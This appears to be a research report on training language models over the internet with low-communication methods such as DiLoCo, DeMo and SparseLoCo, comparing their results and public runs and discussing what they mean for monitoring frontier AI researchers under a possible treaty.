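# Training AI models over the internet: small teams, their distance from the frontier, and what they mean for monitoring AI researchers

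## What internet-distributed training is and why its staff matter to treaty verification

Internet-distributed training means training one AI model on machines at many sites that exchange updates over ordinary internet links. AI models are usually trained in one building, or in a few buildings that a single company owns and wires together. Since about 2024, a handful of startups have trained language models over the internet, on hardware lent by outside firms and individuals on several continents.

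Internet-distributed training matters for any future treaty that limits AI development. Inspectors would need a way to detect forbidden training at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date and the computing power used to train them. Most proposals rely on locating the chips. Inspectors could also track the people who know how to train such models, if they can find them.

### How a model learns across many chips

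A language model predicts what comes next in a passage of text, using a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of its training. Software feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error. This list of changes is called the gradient. The software adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or reasoner, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the software reinforces whatever led to good answers.

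DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, illustrates the scale of training a large model. Its developer, DeepSeek (2024), reports that it has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Pretraining took 2.66 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. A single GPU would have needed about 300 years, but DeepSeek used 2,048 in one cluster and finished in under two months.

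Engineers divide this work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, then the groups average their gradients. Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among chips, so that one chip computes the first few layers and passes its results to the next chip. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a single layer across chips.

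All of these kinds of parallelism generate traffic, which determines the machine's layout. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, but the rate between servers falls to tens of gigabytes per second. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism, which generates the most traffic, inside the server and let the other kinds cross the slower network.

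The copies in data parallelism normally exchange gradients at every step. Otherwise, each would learn from different text and drift away from the others, and a gradient computed on one copy would fit the rest less and less well. Standard training therefore makes every chip wait for the exchange to finish before starting the next step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which processing a batch takes four seconds and the exchange takes one more, so the chips sit idle 20% of the time. Over the public internet, the exchange might take 60 seconds, and the chips would do useful work only 6.25% of the time.

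When every chip has to wait for the others, one broken chip also stops the whole run. Meta's Llama 3 405B trained on 16,384 GPUs and, as Avraham and colleagues note, suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. A data centre operator can cope with this because it owns the hardware, keeps spares and restarts from a recent saved copy. Owners of borrowed machines may switch them off without warning, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

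### What happens over a home internet connection

A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows most clearly how much the links matter. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated how long participants would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 using plain data parallelism over typical consumer uplinks of 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

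1. **Number of updates.** 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000 updates.
2. **Data per update.** 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ≈ 21.5 trillion bits. Each machine sends that much and receives that much, so the total is about 43 trillion bits.
3. **Time per update.** 43 trillion bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days.
4. **Whole run.** 235,000 updates × 8.3 days ≈ 1.95 million days, or about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds down to 5,000.

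The calculation excludes computing time, so faster chips would not change the result. It also slightly underestimates the transfer time, because it uses DeepSeek's largest batch size, 63 million tokens, and smaller batches would mean more updates. The links between servers in DeepSeek's cluster carried 50 gigabytes per second, about 6,700 times as much as the home uplink. One of these links could move the same traffic in roughly ten months. The cluster was faster than that because many links worked in parallel, each carrying data for only part of the model.

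Nobody trains this way, and the 5,000 years is not a limit on what the internet allows. Machines can save time by exchanging updates less often, as in the DiLoCo method and its successors, or by compressing what they send. In the illustration from Kryś and colleagues, exchanging updates once every 500 steps instead of every step raises the share of time the chips are busy from 6.25% to over 97%. However, a model whose copies have trained separately for 500 steps may learn less from the same text, and experiments are needed to measure how much less.

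### One company's many sites, or many parties' machines

Large AI companies also spread training across distant sites, but they do it because they are running out of places where the grid can supply enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. The run would use data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern US, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre.

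Each link in that network would carry 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times the home uplink in the previous example. At every training step, the data centres could then exchange full gradients in under a quarter of a second. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres. In multi-site training like this, one company connects several of its own data centres with dedicated fibre. If the company can afford enough cable, it can keep the ordinary training method, which internet-distributed projects have to change.

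Kryś and colleagues classify training setups by whether the computing takes place at one location or many, and by whether one party or several contribute to it.

| | One party | Many parties |
|---|---|---|
| **One location** | Grok 3 (xAI) | No known example |
| **Many locations** | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

They propose to call the lower left box "distributed" and the lower right box "decentralised". The literature has not settled on these terms. "Distributed training" originally meant any training on more than one GPU, which now covers every large model. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" both for its 23 company-owned sites and for volunteers on home connections. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, which is mostly about the power problem, uses it for training spread over several data centres. Developers of internet-distributed models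 use both words for their own work. To judge a claim that "decentralised training" has reached the frontier, or is nowhere near it, a reader needs to know which box the writer means. "Multi-site" and "internet-distributed" are safer terms because they indicate who owns the machines and what connects them.

The scheme is less useful for describing the people involved, because Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as having no central coordinating entity, yet acknowledge that no project has fully achieved this. In Agora, the system that Avraham and colleagues built, a program called the Authorizer admits each machine and assigns it a part of the model. The operator can shut a machine out by not renewing its credential. Most of the "many parties" in such a run take part by supplying hardware.

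Two groups of people take part in a training run. The core team designs the method, writes the software and runs the training. Compute contributors lend machines and need little or no knowledge of how to train a model. A run may have hundreds of contributors but a core team small enough to fit in one room.

### The main projects and their precedent

Strangers have pooled their computers for science since the 1990s, when SETI@home began using volunteers' machines to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, became much larger. At its peak it used some 280,000 GPUs and was the first computing project of any kind to pass 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, according to Kryś and colleagues (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). *GPT@home*, from Gensyn, another startup in the field, presents these projects as a model for AI training.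 They do show that people are willing to lend hardware, but the comparison is weaker technically, because each SETI@home computer could analyse its share of the data independently, whereas the copies of a model in training have to keep exchanging information.

Four organisations account for most of the work that follows.

- Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on several continents in 2024, and has since become a cloud-computing company that investors valued at $1 billion in July 2026, according to The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*.
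- Nous Research built the Psyche network for internet-distributed training, and in October 2026 it raised $90 million to sell its Hermes AI agent to businesses, as Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, reports.
- Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model through the blockchain network Bittensor, which it left in April 2026 after accusing a co-founder of holding too much control, as reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).
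- Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, splits a model among its contributors so that none of them ever holds all of it.

These are companies with investors, and the amounts they raise have grown quickly. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues estimated that six prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. Nous Research's October round alone is more than half that amount.

Some runs are whitelisted, meaning that only approved contributors may supply compute, while others are permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can take part. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) classes INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience model as whitelisted and its own run as permissionless. Because participants in a permissionless run may send useless or harmful updates, Covenant AI's software scores contributions before using them. A permissionless run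 may have contributors the core team can't name, but it still needs people to write the scoring software.

### The question for treaty verification

If governments agreed to limit the training of more capable models, the obvious way to detect cheating would be to monitor computing power, because frontier training has needed huge numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical means for enforcing such rules, observes that most of them assume training happens in identifiable data centres, and calls that assumption "increasingly fragile". Epoch AI similarly says that many proposals for regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier.

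If hardware becomes harder to monitor, inspectors will have more reason to monitor people. A treaty could rely partly on keeping track of those able to train frontier models. Site-based monitoring would track them where they work, through inspections and on-site interviews. Employer-based monitoring would track them through the organisations that employ them, using staff declarations, interviews and hiring records. Both approaches assume that few people can train such models and that inspectors can find them through a workplace or an employer.

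Internet-distributed training does not necessarily break that assumption, because the staff can be in one place even when the machines are scattered. A company could borrow GPUs on four continents while all its engineers share an office and a payroll. Conversely, researchers who have never met could rent one ordinary cluster. An inspector would worry most about a small core team that works from homes in several countries, has no common employer, and trains over the internet on other people's machines.

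The question is whether such a team could one day train a frontier model, and whether monitoring through workplaces and employers would miss it. The answer depends partly on technical factors, such as how well the methods work and how much hardware they can attract. It also depends on how many skilled people a run requires and how they organise themselves.

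## Controlled experiments on training with little communication

Researchers test a low-communication method by training the same model twice on the same amount of text, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with the new method. They usually compare the runs by their loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. If the two losses match, the new method has reduced network traffic without making the model learn less.

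Researchers ran most of these experiments inside data centres with fast links, and counted the traffic or limited it in software. The results therefore measure how well a model learns when its copies rarely communicate. They provide little evidence about how dropped connections or dishonest contributors would affect a run.

Google DeepMind, a frontier laboratory, developed the best-known method, DiLoCo. Google researchers also developed its two main successors and wrote the largest study of how it scales. The startups produced most of the other methods. Nous Research developed DeMo and DisTrO, Covenant AI and several Montreal universities developed SparseLoCo, and Pluralis Research developed subspace networks. Because Google published DiLoCo in full, a small team can start from a frontier laboratory's method instead of inventing its own.

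### DiLoCo: hundreds of steps alone, then one together

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues described Distributed Low-Communication (DiLoCo) training, in which each copy of the model, or replica, trains alone for hundreds of steps before the replicas combine their results. A replica can run on one machine or on a whole cluster with fast internal links. Each round of training and combining has five stages.

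1. Every replica starts from the same weights, θ<sub>old</sub>, and reads its own share of the text.
2. It takes H inner steps using AdamW, the standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes. It sends nothing during this time.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is its pseudo-gradient: Δ<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>.
4. The k replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>k</sub>) ÷ k.
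5. All replicas take the same outer step: m<sub>new</sub> = βm<sub>old</sub> + Δ, and then θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − α(Δ + βm<sub>new</sub>).

In the last stage, m is the momentum, a running total of past pseudo-gradients. The number β, typically 0.9, controls how slowly old rounds fade from that total, and α is the size of the outer step.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00, and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Without momentum, and with α set to 1, the new weight would be 0.92, the plain average of the two results. Momentum lowers the weight further if earlier rounds also lowered it. When the DeepMind team tried an outer step without momentum, the model learned noticeably less.

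The main experiment used a model with 150 million parameters. The team trained it in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then made eight replicas and trained each for another 64,000 steps. The replicas communicated every 500 steps, or 128 times instead of 64,000. The team reported perplexity, which is the loss on a different scale. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of text and computing.

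DiLoCo's small advantage over data parallelism is less meaningful than it seems. To use eight times the hardware, the baseline processed batches eight times as large, and very large batches use text inefficiently. When the same computing power went into eight times as many steps of ordinary size, perplexity fell to 14.72, though that run would have taken eight times as long. A fair reading is that DiLoCo matched data parallelism at equal speed with 500 times less communication.

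Communicating even less often did little harm at first. Going from 50 inner steps between communications to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, the experiments were tiny, and the largest model had 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* reproduced the method in open source and trained a model across two continents and four countries, but concluded that the method works well only in specific scenarios.

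For the DeepSeek-sized model on a 60 Mbps home connection, exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the transfer time from about 5,300 years to just under 11 years. That is still far too slow, so later methods also reduce the size of each message.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo sends little data overall, but sends it in bursts. Every few hundred steps, each replica has to transmit an update as large as the model, and it can't continue training until the exchange finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to the method.

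First, they divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronised them at different times. With two fragments and 100 inner steps, for example, the replicas exchange the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each exchange is smaller, so the connection needs less peak capacity. Second, each replica kept training while a fragment was in transit and merged the result a few steps later. Third, the replicas sent each number in the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits instead of 32, but still added the numbers at full precision.

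The team compared Streaming DiLoCo with data parallelism by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens of text, using two replicas and 100 inner steps. Both runs ended with a loss of 2.45. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the model scored 54.2% with Streaming DiLoCo and 53.9% with data parallelism. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes, about 400 times as much as the 11 terabytes Streaming DiLoCo exchanged. The team estimated that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the run would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with data parallelism.

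The three changes depend on each other more than this suggests. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to use the second change alone, letting replicas train during the exchange but synchronising the whole model at once. Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings from the original streaming experiments. Synchronising in fragments apparently keeps training stable as well as smoothing the traffic. A team that copies only part of a published recipe can therefore fail in ways it would not expect from the original experiments.

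In Streaming DiLoCo, if one replica falls behind or fails, the others still have to wait for it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this wait by adding a central program, the "syncer", which holds the shared copy of the weights.

Each replica trains at its own speed and reports its progress to the syncer. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer waits only for a minimum number of replicas, which can be as low as one, and then briefly for others that are nearly ready. It collects the fragment from those replicas, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, takes the outer step and sends out the result. A replica that has dropped out misses that round. If it has been away for long, it copies the current weights from a healthy replica before rejoining.

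Google tested this by simulating failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Under those conditions, data parallelism would spend 58% of its time on useful work, even with software that automatically removes broken machines, while eight decoupled replicas would spend 88%. Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using decoupled replicas with these simulated interruptions. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism without any failures. Models with 2 and 9 billion parameters also scored about the same as their baselines.

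In another experiment, over real distances, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas spread across four regions of the United States. It ran about as fast as with all eight in one data centre. Data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower, but Google had reserved no extra network capacity for it and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". All the sites belonged to Google, so this was multi-site training. However, the run could continue after losing machines, which a run on borrowed hardware would also need to do.

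### DeMo and DisTrO: sending the fast-moving part of the momentum

In Nous Research's DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), the machines still communicate at every step, but each sends only a small part of what it has learned (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024). The method builds on the momentum that most training software already stores for each weight, which is a running total of recent gradients. In ordinary data parallelism, all machines have the same momentum because they average their gradients first, whereas DeMo lets each machine's momentum develop separately.

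At every step, each machine does the following:

1. It calculates a gradient from its own text and adds it to its own momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform to each. JPEG compression uses the same operation to describe a block of an image as a sum of wave patterns, most of which contribute little.
3. It picks the k largest of the 4,096 coefficients in each block and sends only those. They represent the parts of the momentum that have built up fastest.
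4. It subtracts some or all of what it sent from its own momentum. The rest stays and keeps accumulating, so a slow but steady trend eventually becomes large enough to send.
5. It combines the coefficients from all machines, reverses the transform and updates the weights. Every machine makes the same update, so their weights never drift apart.

Without the subtraction in the fourth step, a machine would keep selecting the same large coefficients and never send the smaller ones. When the researchers switched the subtraction off, training got clearly worse.

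The experiments used models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with 64 H100 GPUs. For the smaller model, sending 8 coefficients per block reduced each GPU's upload from 637 to 7.5 megabytes per step, a factor of 85, and the model scored slightly higher than the AdamW baseline on three benchmarks. For the larger model, sending 16 coefficients per block reduced the upload from 2,417 to 55 megabytes, a factor of 44, and the model again scored slightly higher than the baseline.

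Those baselines used recommended learning rates, because a full search would have cost too much. In a shorter test on the smaller model, the researchers tuned AdamW thoroughly, and it beat DeMo after the same number of updates. Training with DeMo therefore probably makes slightly less progress per update than training with well-tuned AdamW, which the main comparison doesn't show.

Downloads are a bigger problem for large networks, because different machines select different coefficients and each machine has to receive a separate list from every other one. Peng and colleagues calculate that with eight machines and 32 coefficients per block, DeMo reduces uploads 128-fold but downloads only 16-fold. By the same arithmetic, the saving on downloads would disappear at 128 machines. They recommend DeMo for linking a small number of data centres, each of which counts as one large machine.

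Nous Research first announced this line of work in August 2024, in a preliminary report under the name DisTrO. The company said it had trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model while cutting the traffic per step from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes, a factor of 857. The report gave results but did not explain the algorithm. The DeMo paper, which followed a few months later, describes the algorithm, proves that it converges and includes the code, but claims a smaller reduction in traffic, by a factor of 44 to 85, at comparable quality.

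Most of the difference between the reduction factors of 857 and 44 appears to come from the baseline. The compressed traffic is similar in the two tests: 86.8 megabytes for DisTrO, and 55 or 110 for the larger DeMo model, depending on whether it sends 16 or 32 coefficients per block. But the uncompressed figure of 74.4 gigabytes is about 30 times the DeMo paper's figure for a model of almost the same size. Nous Research must have counted ordinary traffic differently in the two cases. The DeMo figures are the safer estimate of what the method saves.

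### SparseLoCo: rare exchanges and small messages

DiLoCo reduces how often replicas communicate, and DeMo reduces how much they send. Combining the two is hard. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, sending only the largest values of the pseudo-gradient hurt the model, but sending all the values at low precision did not. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found the same when they added this selection to ordinary DiLoCo. They suspected that the cause was the shared momentum in the outer step, which keeps pushing the model in the direction of the few large values it has received.

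Their method, SparseLoCo, removes the shared momentum. Each replica instead keeps a private record, e, of everything it has not yet sent. After its inner steps, replica i has a pseudo-gradient Δ<sub>i</sub>, as in DiLoCo, and then makes these calculations:

- Add the new pseudo-gradient to the record: e<sub>i</sub> ← βe<sub>i</sub> + Δ<sub>i</sub>, with β = 0.95.
- Select the k largest values in each block and round them: s<sub>i</sub> = Q(Top-k(e<sub>i</sub>)).
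- Remove what it is about to send from the record: e<sub>i</sub> ← e<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>.
- Average the messages from all R replicas and update the weights: θ ← θ − α(s<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>R</sub>) ÷ R.

Engineers call this record error feedback. Suppose one value in the pseudo-gradient is 0.03 in every round, and the replica sends only values above 0.08. Without the record, the replica would never send this value. But the record grows from 0.030 to 0.059 and then 0.086, so the replica sends the value in the third round.

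The rounding function Q stores each selected value in 2 bits, which allows only four different levels. A replica also has to say where in the block each value belongs. A block has 4,096 positions, and since 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096, a position takes 12 bits. If a replica sends 64 values from each block, the compression is as follows:

- Full block: 4,096 values × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- Message: 64 values × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits
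- Ratio: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

This 146-fold compression applies to each exchange, in addition to the saving from exchanging rarely. It is measured against 32-bit numbers. Compared with the 8-bit numbers the team used for its DiLoCo baseline, the message is about 37 times smaller.

In the main experiment, Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo took 15 inner steps between exchanges. Each replica's total upload is the size of each message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

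| Method | Share of values sent | Loss | Size of each message | Exchanges | Total upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism (AdamW) | 100% | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

SparseLoCo's loss came within 0.01 of data parallelism's with about 890 times less upload, and it beat DiLoCo while sending about 30 times less. The team attributes this to the private records doing the job of the shared momentum. When they removed the momentum from DiLoCo, its loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. When they replaced it with private records and repeatedly deleted the largest entries, as SparseLoCo does, the loss stayed at 2.76.

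Error feedback also seems to be what makes 2-bit values usable. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, which doesn't use it, going from 16 bits to 4 made almost no difference, but going to 2 bits raised the loss by 32%. SparseLoCo, which does use it, performed no worse at 2 bits and failed only at 1 bit.

The poor result for DeMo conflicts with the experiments by Nous Research, in which DeMo beat DiLoCo at similar levels of compression. Each team got the better result for its own method, which it knew best how to tune. SparseLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo is better supported because it held across several model sizes and intervals between exchanges, though it narrowed in the largest test. With 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and 50 inner steps, that test gave losses of 2.34 for data parallelism, 2.36 for SparseLoCo and 2.37 for DiLoCo.

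These savings bring the DeepSeek-sized example much closer to practical. With 500 inner steps and 146-fold compression, a home connection could upload an update in about 41 minutes. Downloading the updates of 31 other replicas at the same speed would take another 21 hours. The whole run would need 470 such exchanges, which would take about 14 months. A faster connection would shorten that considerably, but no home computer could hold the model.

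### Splitting the model among small machines

In DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo, every replica contains the full model and, during training, must also store AdamW's running averages, which take up twice as much space as the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues put the total at 1,117 gigabytes, the combined memory of 14 H100 GPUs. DiLoCo needs two-thirds more, because each replica also stores the last shared weights and the momentum for the outer step. Streaming DiLoCo can keep nearly all of this additional data in the servers' ordinary memory, which cuts the extra GPU memory needed to about 2%. Even then, only a contributor with at least two well-equipped servers could take part.

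Pipeline parallelism avoids this because each machine holds only a few of the model's layers and sends its results (activations) to the next. At the end of the pipeline, the software measures the error, and the machines pass gradients back. A data centre does this over fast cables between machines that rarely fail. Over the internet, losing one machine would stop the pipeline.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) solved that problem by assigning several machines to each stage. Each machine sends its activations to whichever machine is available in the next stage, so the software builds a new, temporary pipeline for each piece of work. If a machine disappears, the others in its stage take over, and the software can move machines from a stage that has plenty to one that has too few.

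They also showed that bigger models suit slow networks better. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n<sup>3</sup> operations, but a matrix has only n<sup>2</sup> numbers to send. Doubling n therefore requires eight times as much computing but only four times as much traffic, so chips spend a larger share of their time computing. The team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on T4 GPUs, cheap chips with 16 gigabytes of memory, over links slower than 200 Mbps. Many of the model's layers shared weights, and without sharing it would have had about 13 billion parameters.

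Pipeline stages can't work alone for hundreds of steps, as DiLoCo replicas can, because each stage needs the previous stage's output for every batch. Machines therefore have to send activations constantly, and activations are hard to compress. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that each stage computes with the previous stage's distorted activations and adds distortion of its own, whereas replicas make different errors when they compress their gradients, and these can cancel out in the average.

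In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Pluralis Research designed the model so that its activations are easy to compress. It restricted certain weight matrices so that the activations are always combinations of a small, fixed set of directions that every machine knows in advance. Each machine then sends only how far the activations extend along each direction, and the next machine reconstructs them in full. Pluralis reports compression of up to 99% both ways between machines. In its experiments, models with billions of parameters learned as well over 80 Mbps connections as in a data centre with 100-gigabit links, which are more than a thousand times faster.

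Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues trained on Agora, has activations of 5,120 numbers per token. With 100-fold compression, each of its seven stages has to pass on only about 51. But according to *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, developers have to modify AdamW to keep the weights within the allowed directions and add a fixed correction at every stage. A team therefore can't apply the technique to a standard design without changing the design, and most of what the field knows about training large models comes from standard designs.

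*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines these approaches. A group of small machines can form a pipeline that acts as one replica, and the replicas use SparseLoCo to exchange updates stage by stage. Such a network could include both well-equipped data centres and contributors who own a few GPUs.

### How much each additional replica costs

A frontier-scale run on borrowed hardware might need thousands of replicas. The controlled experiments used far fewer, and they indicate that the model learns less from the same text as the number of replicas grows.

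Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this most carefully in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 DiLoCo replicas that synchronised every 30 steps. For each size, they kept the total amount of text the same regardless of the number of replicas. They searched for the best learning rates and batch size for every combination, then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the final loss for some of the sizes.

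| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

DiLoCo with a single replica beats data parallelism at every size in the table. It saves no communication, so the gain comes purely from the extra momentum in the outer step. Loss rises with each doubling of replicas, except from one to two at 10 billion parameters. Two replicas are still slightly better than data parallelism in the larger models, but four and eight are worse.

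Charles and colleagues emphasise that the penalty shrinks as models grow. It clearly does up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four replicas, the gap to data parallelism is the same 0.006 at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion. The trend lines fitted to the smaller models predict that four replicas should have overtaken data parallelism before 10 billion, which did not happen. Slightly poor tuning might explain this, because the two largest models used predicted settings instead of a full search, but these results do not support assuming that the penalty vanishes at frontier scale.

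Differences in the third decimal place matter because loss falls very slowly as training uses more computing power. In the team's fitted formula, loss is proportional to N<sup>−0.0985</sup>, where N is the number of parameters. The amount of text grows in proportion to N, so computing power grows in proportion to N<sup>2</sup>. Lowering the loss by 1% therefore takes roughly 22% more computing power. On that basis, using eight replicas instead of one takes about 1.9 times the computing power at 90 million parameters and 1.3 times at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI uses a single figure of about 1.5.

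Epoch AI then extrapolates to 10,000 replicas and arrives at a penalty of about 6 times. The number follows if every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the cost by another 1.5:

- 10,000 = 8<sup>4.43</sup>, so going from 1 to 10,000 replicas amounts to 4.43 eightfold increases.
- 1.5<sup>4.43</sup> ≈ 6.

To produce an equally good model, a run with 10,000 replicas would thus need about six times as much computing power as a run with one. This estimate is very sensitive to the penalty at eight replicas. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their data gives a penalty of 1.63 there instead of 1.5, which would raise the penalty at 10,000 replicas to almost 9.

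The larger uncertainty is whether the pattern holds at all so far out. Ten thousand replicas is 1,250 times the largest number in the scaling study. Other experiments went somewhat further, but not by much:

- The original DiLoCo study went up to 64 replicas, with a 150-million-parameter model. It did not hold computing power constant, so every added replica brought more text and more computation. Even so, 64 replicas did hardly better than 8, with a perplexity of 14.96 against 15.02.
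- SparseLoCo's developers tried 32 with a 512-million-parameter model. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.81 with 8 replicas to 2.93 with 32, an increase of 4.3%. The fitted formula from the scaling study predicts only 1.6%. SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo, but its best loss also rose, from 2.78 to 2.88.
- Google went up to 16 in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, with a 2-billion-parameter model. Compared with 8 replicas, the average score on text benchmarks was unchanged, but the score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 33.6.

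The SparseLoCo result is the most worrying of these because it suggests that the penalty can grow faster than Epoch AI's extrapolation assumes. But it comes from a small model that synchronised every 50 steps instead of 30, and larger models may tolerate more replicas. Nobody has published a test that would settle whether the extrapolation underestimates the penalty.

Another reason to expect trouble with 10,000 replicas is practical. The replicas have to divide each batch of text among themselves, and the best total batch size grows much more slowly than the number of replicas. In the scaling study, the best batch was only about twice as large with eight times as many replicas. DeepSeek's largest batch had 63 million tokens. Split among 10,000 replicas, it would give each one 6,300 tokens per step, or about three of the passages that Charles and colleagues used in training. A gradient computed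 from so little text is very noisy.

Experiments on larger models have not filled this gap. The largest tested DiLoCoX, which combines DiLoCo with pipeline parallelism. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), its developers used it on a 107-billion-parameter model over links they had slowed to 1 gigabit per second. They reported training 357 times faster than with ordinary data parallelism, with almost no loss of quality. However, they trained the model only partially, and a short run can't show whether a small disadvantage grows over trillions of tokens.

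Organisers can reduce the penalty by using fewer, larger replicas. If 10,000 machines formed 100 pipelines of 100 machines each, the penalty would be about 2.5 times instead of 6, by the same extrapolation. But the machines would then have to exchange activations continuously, and the run would depend on the least-tested compression methods.

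## Public pretraining runs over the internet

Four public runs have tested pretraining over the internet with real contributors and unreliable connections, which most of the controlled experiments left out. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024, and Nous Research trained Consilience in 2025. Covenant AI and Pluralis Research published results for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B in 2026.

Pluralis measured its own training compute. The other compute figures in the table use the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B needed about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A dash marks figures that Nous Research left out of its posts on the start and end of Consilience.

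| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion of a planned 20 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Contributed hardware at one time | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | – | On average 16.9 peers with at least 8 B200s each | About 60 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs |
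| Contributors over the run | 30 | – | At least 70 peer IDs | 330 nodes |
| Who could join | Approved contributors | Approved contributors | Anyone with the hardware whose updates scored well | Anyone with a suitable GPU and connection, if a place was free |
| Time spent computing | 83–96% of each round | – | 94.5% of each round | Not comparable; 63% of a data centre's efficiency |
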